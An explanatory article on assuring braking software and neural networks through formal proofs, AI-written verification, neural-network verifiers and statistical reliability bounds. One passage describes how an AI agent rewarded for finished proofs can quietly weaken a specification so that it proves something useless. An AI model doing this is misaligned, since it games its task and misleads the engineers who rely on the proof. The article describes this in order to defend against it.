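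Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving properties of the compiled binary directly. They then need to model the processor's instructions, but they don't need to model the programming language or trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for complete runs of a program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. The proof assumes a specific processor and an operating system that grants every request for memory. The proven property still holds if the program crashes while starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before then. That may be acceptable for a security property, but not for braking software, which must run to be useful.

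### How AI has changed the cost

Verification used to take so much effort that only a few projects used it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort for seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The CompCert compiler's proofs are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

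AI systems can now write most such proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave 423 benchmark specifications in Lean to GPT-5.4, which produced verified code for 95.0% of them within 50 calls per task. Results on real software followed within months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

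All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzz tests. Each test passes generated data to a library through one entry point and can show only that the library didn't fail on the inputs tried. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions.

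The proved property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this property for 239 entry points. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

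These proofs cover only the specified entry points and inputs, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Anthropic notes, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library. The theorems do not apply to those versions, although the bug fixes can carry over to them.

Freedom from crashes is also a weak property. A median filter that always returned the largest of its three readings instead of the middle one would never crash, but one faulty sensor could then stop the car from braking. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can exclude such bugs. Claude did prove a stronger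 property of one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, by checking it against the published standard for the format.

### When the specification is wrong

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. However, the checker cannot check whether the specification matches what its author wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if the remaining work needs experts, but independent evidence also supports their view.

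In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code and two other AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each problem, the agent turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then writes the program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all the steps for one problem. The new agents completed up to 59, and errors in the references caused many of the failures. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 references to be wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The agents succeeded on up to 96.2% of the problems without such defects.

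In Claude's first run, 102 of its specifications failed the equivalence test, 4 of them because Claude ran out of time. Claude blamed the reference alone in 66 cases, its own specification in 9 and both in 1. In the other 22, it judged that both were defensible readings of the English. Such ambiguity is hard to remove. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 problems, it wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched a reference. The requirement for the median filter has a similar gap, since it does not specify the output when no two sensors agree.

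People write wrong specifications even for small problems, and AI agents can help find the errors. Letting an AI system write both the specification and the proof without review is riskier. Suppose it changes the median filter's specification to "if all three readings lie within *e* of *t*, so does the output". The theorem is true and easy to prove, but the average and the largest of the three readings also meet this specification, so the theorem no longer offers any protection against a faulty sensor. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way.

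They also describe a case in which translation made the assumption impossible. Researchers gave a system that translates mathematics into Lean a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct result is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

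The model of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but reflected little of etcd's code. Proofs about compiled binaries avoid this problem because nobody has to rewrite the program as a model, although the model of the processor still has to be correct.

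Engineers can test a specification on example values before they rely on it. For a true gap of 27 m and an error of 2 m, readings of 26, 28 and 90 m satisfy the original specification's assumption but not the weakened one's. Engineers can also check that a deliberately faulty filter, such as one that returns the largest reading, fails the specification. Review by a second AI system is less reliable. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

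Another safeguard is to stop the system that writes the proof from changing the specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlphaProof Code*, when they verified security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and separate agents had to prove exactly the approved statements. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The specifications and processor model on which the proofs rest are much shorter, at about 26,000 lines, but still three times as long as seL4's C code.

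Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that projects such as seL4 and CompCert still had bugs, even though they went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them. AI now produces verified software far too quickly for that kind of scrutiny. Keles wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and everything they trusted. For the median filter, an assurance case would then claim that if at least two readings are within *e* of the true distance, the source code's output is too, assuming the readings are real numbers in the same unit and from the same moment. The compiler, the chip and the sensors would each need a separate claim.

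## What can be proved about a neural network

A trained neural network is also a program. Once training ends, its parameters no longer change, and running it takes only additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. Engineers can therefore prove a requirement on a network if they can state it in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The usual form is:

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

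For a network that commands the brakes based on the gap and speed, *X* could contain all gaps below 27 m at speeds of 15 to 20 m/s, and *Y* could contain all decelerations of at least 8 m/s². A network verifier finds an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y* (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### Bounds and cases

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The unit is active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. A tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 could have these units:

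- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* ≤ 1. The method that needs the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose. The two units can't both reach 1, because *h*₁ does so only if *x*₂ = 0 and *h*₂ only if *x*₂ = 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this shared input.

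Splitting the problem by which units are active gives an exact answer:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

In each case the network is a linear function, so its maximum is easy to find. The value of *y* is at most 1, and it equals 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1.

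A verifier can often skip some of the cases. If *h*₁ is inactive, then *y* = *h*₂, and the interval bound gives *y* ≤ 1, so the verifier need not split on *h*₂. Splitting only where the bound is too loose is called branch and bound.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. That gives *h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. When we add these, *x*₂ cancels out, and we get *y* ≤ *x*₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5 without splitting.

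Another option is to split the inputs. If we cut the range of *x*₂ into *n* equal slices, the interval bounds give *y* ≤ 1 + 1/*n*, so ten slices prove that *y* is at most 1.1. Ten slices for each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle, but an image with thousands of pixel values would produce far too many boxes to check.

Splitting on units has a similar problem, because each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, many units are always active or always inactive for the inputs in *X*, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

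### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Before 2017, verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues verified properties of much larger networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 GB, and this size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

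Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, treats the network as a set of linear constraints linked by ReLU units. It starts from values that may violate some of these constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often made it unnecessary to split on the others.

Reluplex proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in the specified situations. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault that the developers planned to fix by retraining.

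Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached a result. The developers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. In this case the specification needed correcting, as with many of the faulty references in the CLEVER benchmark.

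ACAS Xu suited this kind of proof unusually well because its few inputs have a clear physical meaning and the table had already defined the right answers. Its 186 verification problems are now a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all of them within the 116-second limit per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds.

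*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems. On the main track, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, solved the most problems, 3,164 of 3,373. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

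These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advisories in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
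| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stable flight | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all its properties. Transformers, the architecture behind today's much larger frontier AI models, contain more kinds of non-linear function than ReLU networks. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a simple method could prove. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 problems for the quadrotor network, the smallest in the table, and no other tool solved more than 9.

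Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that none exists is harder to check, and most users who cite one in an assurance case have to trust the tool. The organisers penalised 8 of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN for one answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but this benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples. ACT received 10 penalties on other benchmarks. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a property as proved if the extreme outputs it finds by sampling and optimisation do not violate it. Its developer calls such results unsound, but the scoring still accepted 204 of them.

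Rounding is a further difficulty because many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network, like the median filter, runs in floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex itself used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee a correct verdict. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove the verifier from the trusted base.

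### Controllers in a loop with the vehicle

Each command a network gives a vehicle changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, so a proof about a single decision does not show that the vehicle stays safe. Closed-loop analysis therefore combines the network with a model of the vehicle. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for all of them, and uses the vehicle model to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this step by step and checks that no set contains an unsafe state. CORA, one of the competition's tools, can do this for a network that must keep a car at a safe distance.

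Suppose a network controls the brakes of a car that is 40 to 42 m from a stationary obstacle and moving at 19 to 20 m/s. For each 0.1 s step, the verifier proves that the network commands a deceleration of 6 to 8 m/s² for every gap and speed possible at that point. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the car's speed changes only at the end of each step. After the first step, the gap is between 38 and 40.1 m and the speed between 18.2 and 19.4 m/s. After 2 s, the gap is between 11.4 and 19.2 m and the speed between 3 and 8 m/s. After 3.4 s, the car has stopped in every case, more than 5 m from the obstacle.

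The ranges have grown a lot, with the range of gaps going from 2 m wide at the start to 7.8 m wide after 2 s. Part of this growth comes from the method, which combines the highest speed with the weakest braking even though the network may always brake hardest when the car is fastest. If the car had started 30 m from the obstacle, the calculated set would have included a collision, and the analysis couldn't have excluded a crash even if none was possible. Tighter sets, which keep track of how the variables depend on each other, reduce the problem but take longer to compute.

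Replacing a network with a simpler approximation can make a system easier to analyse. One competition benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers had approximated the controller with linear formulas, each covering a small range of positions and headings with a stated error margin. The verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within the margin. Once this is proved, engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion with the formulas instead of the network. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

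### Learned certificates

Step-by-step analysis covers only a fixed length of time. A certificate can cover a drive of any length. A barrier function, for example, is a function *B* of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- *B* ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- *B* > 0 in every unsafe state.
- From a state with *B* ≤ 0, the system can move only to states with *B* ≤ 0.

By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The states with *B* ≤ 0 form an invariant like those behind the perception contracts.

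For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², one candidate is *B* = *v*²/16 − *g*, the braking distance minus the gap. At 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m, *B* is 0. While the car brakes fully, the gap shrinks at the rate *v* and *v*²/16 shrinks at the rate 2*v* × 8/16 = *v*, so *B* stays constant. If the car starts with *B* ≤ 0 and brakes fully by the time *B* reaches 0, then *B* never becomes positive and the car never hits the obstacle. This ignores the braking delay and the error in the measured gap, which the 29 m threshold in the earlier example allowed for.

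For more complicated systems, engineers may not be able to guess a suitable formula for the certificate *B*, so they train a second network to serve as *B*. Training doesn't guarantee that this network meets the conditions. Engineers therefore join it, the controller and the vehicle model into one large network, and a verifier checks the conditions for every state in a bounded region. They can use any counterexample the verifier finds to retrain the certificate.

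Finding a certificate is hard because there are infinitely many candidates, and perhaps none works for the given controller. Checking one is easier because it only involves a single step from each state. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the engineers found the certificate.

The competition's cersyve benchmark contains 12 such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of them correct and found counterexamples for the other six. The quadrotor benchmark uses a Lyapunov function, a related kind of certificate whose value must decrease as the system moves, so that the quadrotor settles into a steady state. Its designers simplified verification by replacing the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore hold for the approximation. To apply them to a real quadrotor, engineers would also need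 to bound the difference between its motion and the approximation.

### Robust networks can be wrong

For networks that process images, most of the competition's properties concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input that differs from *x* by at most δ in each component. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a camera network that reported a gap of 40 m for every image would be robust at every input, even though the car would never brake.

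A less extreme example is the pair of vision transformers in the competition, which classify small photographs into ten categories. A proof of robustness for one photograph covers every image made by raising each of its 3,072 pixel values by one step, lowering it by one step or leaving it unchanged. There are about 3³⁰⁷² such images, too many to test. But the two networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of the unaltered test photographs correctly.

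Researchers can combine the two requirements by measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the label is right and provably stays right. One image classifier in the competition had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for pixel changes of up to two steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

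Conversely, accurate networks need not be robust. The best of the three traffic-sign networks classified 96.45% of German test signs correctly. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties of these networks, and no tool proved any of the 45.

Certified accuracy also depends on the test images. The proofs cover only images almost identical to those that people have correctly labelled. Rain, dusk or an unfamiliar vehicle changes pixel values by far more than a few steps, so the proofs provide no evidence about, for example, TaxiNet's low accuracy on dark images. Properties that describe physical changes can be just as narrow. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network recognises an object when the camera moves by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 mm, which a car at 20 m/s covers in half a millionth of a second. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 93 of 100 cases.

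In an assurance case, a proof of robustness can support the claim that slight sensor noise will not change a reading by more than a stated amount. It also extends each correct test result to the images closest to the one tested. It cannot support the claim that the camera network measures the gap correctly on the road.

The competition's cGAN benchmark includes a property closer to correctness. It uses a second network, a generator, which produces an image of a vehicle from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image. Because the true distance is an input, the requirement that the estimate be close to it becomes a formal property of the two networks together. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 8 of 21 small ranges of inputs, found counterexamples for 12 and left one unsolved. But the proofs cover only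 images that the generator can produce. The generator is itself learned, and nobody has proved that it puts the vehicle at the right distance or that it can produce every relevant street scene.

### The Collins and EASA project

Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) investigated how such proofs could help certify aircraft equipment, and published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error does not directly affect the control of an aircraft in flight.

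Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how Collins engineers turned requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties. Stability means that small changes to the sensor data change the estimated life of the equipment only a little. A monotonicity requirement could be that stronger signs of wear must not lengthen that estimate. Verifying such properties for all possible inputs would have been ideal but required too much computation, so Kirov and colleagues verified local versions around the points in their test data. They left to future work how well these local versions represent the global properties.

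Collins also submitted three of these networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, to the competition. Some properties concern changes of up to 40% in up to 16 inputs, and others require the estimate to lie in an expected range. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples for 17. These tools can therefore routinely check local properties of such networks, but their proofs do not cover inputs between the test points.

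EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It named scalability as a remaining challenge, especially for models with many inputs. Collins has since worked on how to cover the inputs between test points. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to prove a bound on a network's error for unseen inputs. Engineers normally use statistics for this.

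*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes another Collins analysis, of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Collins confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Cofer, of Collins, thinks engineers could use small networks even in the most critical aircraft functions, provided the inputs are a few well-defined sensor values with known limits. Cofer excludes images, and calls perception the hardest application to verify because the networks are large and requirements are lacking. By this standard, a network that brakes according to the measured gap and speed could qualify, but the camera network that measures the gap could not.

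## Statistical evidence for components that cannot be proved

Nobody can prove that the camera network in the braking example measures gaps correctly on the road, so engineers have to run it many times and count its failures. They can then use the count to calculate an upper bound on how often the network will fail in use.

### From test results to a bound

Suppose each test is one approach to an obstacle, and the network fails if any reading is off by more than 2 m. Engineers draw the approaches at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a car meets in use. Let *p* be the probability that the network fails on an approach drawn this way. The network passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000. Engineers who see 3,000 successes can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is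 at most 0.1%, because a network with a higher *p* would pass every test less than 5% of the time.

In general, the 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. For 99.9% confidence, 0.001 replaces 0.05 and the bound is about 6.9/*n*.

The bound limits the network's failure rate, and the confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. The same 3,000 successes support a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence or 0.23% at 99.9% confidence, and neither confidence level is the share of the time that the network works. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests for the same bound, while making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many at the same confidence. Supporting the assumption that full braking works at least 99% of the time would take 688 successful brake tests in a row at 99.9% confidence, or 299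 at 95%.

If some tests fail, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson method. For *k* failures, it finds the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tests fail. For 3,000 tests, the results are:

| Failures | Observed rate | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99.9% |
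|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.43% |

Engineers have to set the number of tests in advance, because a team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 successes in a row, even with a bad network.

The tests must also be a random sample. With perfect perception, Miao and colleagues' simulated car stayed safe in all 54 scenarios. These were fixed combinations of road, weather and controller, so the result doesn't give a bound on the failure rate in ordinary driving. If they had been 54 random drives, the bound would be 5.4%.

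### The limit at very low failure rates

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this requirement reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

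If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of no failures in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). For *λ* = 10⁻⁹ per hour, this probability falls to 5% after 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 340 years to accumulate those hours, with no failures or software changes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same model for a system that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

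Removing faults as they appear does not overcome the limit. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

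Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. Emergency braking partly fits this exception. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 1,000 hours. One missed emergency per billion hours is then one per million emergencies, and about 3 million simulated emergencies without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. If each takes ten seconds, 1,000 simulators can run them in under nine hours. This method does not work for unnecessary braking, which can happen at any moment of a drive.

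The limit therefore depends on the system and the available evidence. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object that others credit them with a fixed limit they never proposed, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know things about a system besides its test results. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. "Confidence" in this approach means a degree of belief.

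Littlewood and Strigini show how little testing achieves without prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without failure, an observer who started with no opinion should give the system a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. That is 50% for another *t*₀ hours and 9% for ten times as long. If the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, developers who can test for only a thousand must believe almost the whole claim before testing begins.

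A developer might base a prior on code analysis or on a similar product's record, but such evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then use the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the basic formula for the confidence that *p* is at most *b* after *n* successful tests. This confidence is the probability that *p* ≤ *b* and all *n* tests succeed, divided by the probability that all *n* tests succeed.

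Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that *p* is at most 0.01% and has no other opinion. The claim is that *p* is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%. After *n* successes, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*).

This reaches 95% after 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 without the prior belief.

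An even stronger prior is some confidence that the software has no faults at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for this case. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the software has no faults, and it then handles *k* demands without failure, it will handle the next *k* with a probability of at least 97.4% and the next 10*k* with at least 92.7%, compared with 50% and 9% without prior knowledge. But if the assessor has no further beliefs, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero. A proof could justify such confidence for the brake filter, but nothing could justify it for a camera network, which everyone expects to misread some images.

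Conservative methods require much more testing when prior beliefs are weak. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who considers all values of *p* equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. If the assessor commits to only three probabilities from that prior, the worst case requires 39,294 to 46,861 demands, depending on which three are chosen. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars that are meant to have a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. If 43 fatalities occur during the trial, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as classical statistics or standard priors, which already require impractically many.

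Developers can also limit the claim to a short period. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), about 1,000 test flights are far too few to support a claim about the 100 million or more flights that an aircraft type may make in its lifetime. Combined with prior confidence that the software is fault-free, they may be enough to support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet. If no failures occur, the flights in that period support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

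### A reliability model for learned components

An ordinary test shows how a network handles one input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also use its behaviour on similar inputs. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier, a network that assigns labels, gets the next input wrong. It has four steps:

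1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. To choose the size, measure the smallest distance between known examples with different labels.
2. Estimate the probability Op*ᵢ* that an input in use falls in cell *i*, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell to estimate *λᵢ*, the share it misclassifies.
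4. Calculate the overall probability *λ* = Σ Op*ᵢλᵢ* and its uncertainty.

In their first example, Dong and colleagues divide a square into 62,500 cells. Images have far too many cells to examine them all, so they compress the images to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space and examine only a sample of cells. They tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with and without adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

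| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | Ordinary | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Digits | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the ordinary network made so many errors under random changes within each cell that its *λ* is nearly four times its test error. Adversarial training almost doubled the test error but reduced *λ* by two thirds. Which network is better on the road depends on whether real camera noise resembles the random changes, which Dong and colleagues assume are uniform within a cell.

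The low estimates in the first three rows need more scrutiny. If the test data follow the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of *λ*, and for the digits it is 50 to 120 times higher than the estimate in the table. This may be partly because the network was trained on 60,000 of the 70,000 digit images. In the square, many cells contain no labelled example, and the model treats the network's most frequent answer there as correct. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions.

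Their upper bound for the square, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, also looks too low. It is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, and it matches their formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

Dong and colleagues then applied the model to two vehicles that use the object detector YOLOv3. One is an underwater vehicle in a simulated wave tank that has to recognise six objects, including its docking cage and a pipe. They compressed the vehicle's 256 × 256-pixel images to eight numbers and used a cell radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision from 91.7% to 85.4%. This score combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

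The other vehicle is a real wheeled robot that looks for five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its score from 98.8% to 80.1%, and its score for one-way signs from 99.0% to 52.0%. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall, even if the network withstands noise better.

Dong and colleagues checked the model on a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, and the model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. However, the model covers only classification, and they leave object location, detection timing and tracking to future work. A braking system needs all three.

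### Conformal bounds on perception error

The braking contract needs a limit on the error in the measured gap. Conformal prediction gives a limit that holds with at least a probability the engineers choose. They collect *n* images that the network was not trained on and whose true gaps are known, then sort the network's errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a probability *α* of a larger error, the limit is the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 999 images and *α* = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 m, the next error will be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 99%.

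The proof requires the 999 old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which means every order of the 1,000 values is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of images that the engineers might have collected. This average guarantee requires 99 images if the engineers set the limit at the largest error they saw. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of future errors stay below that limit, they need 299 images.

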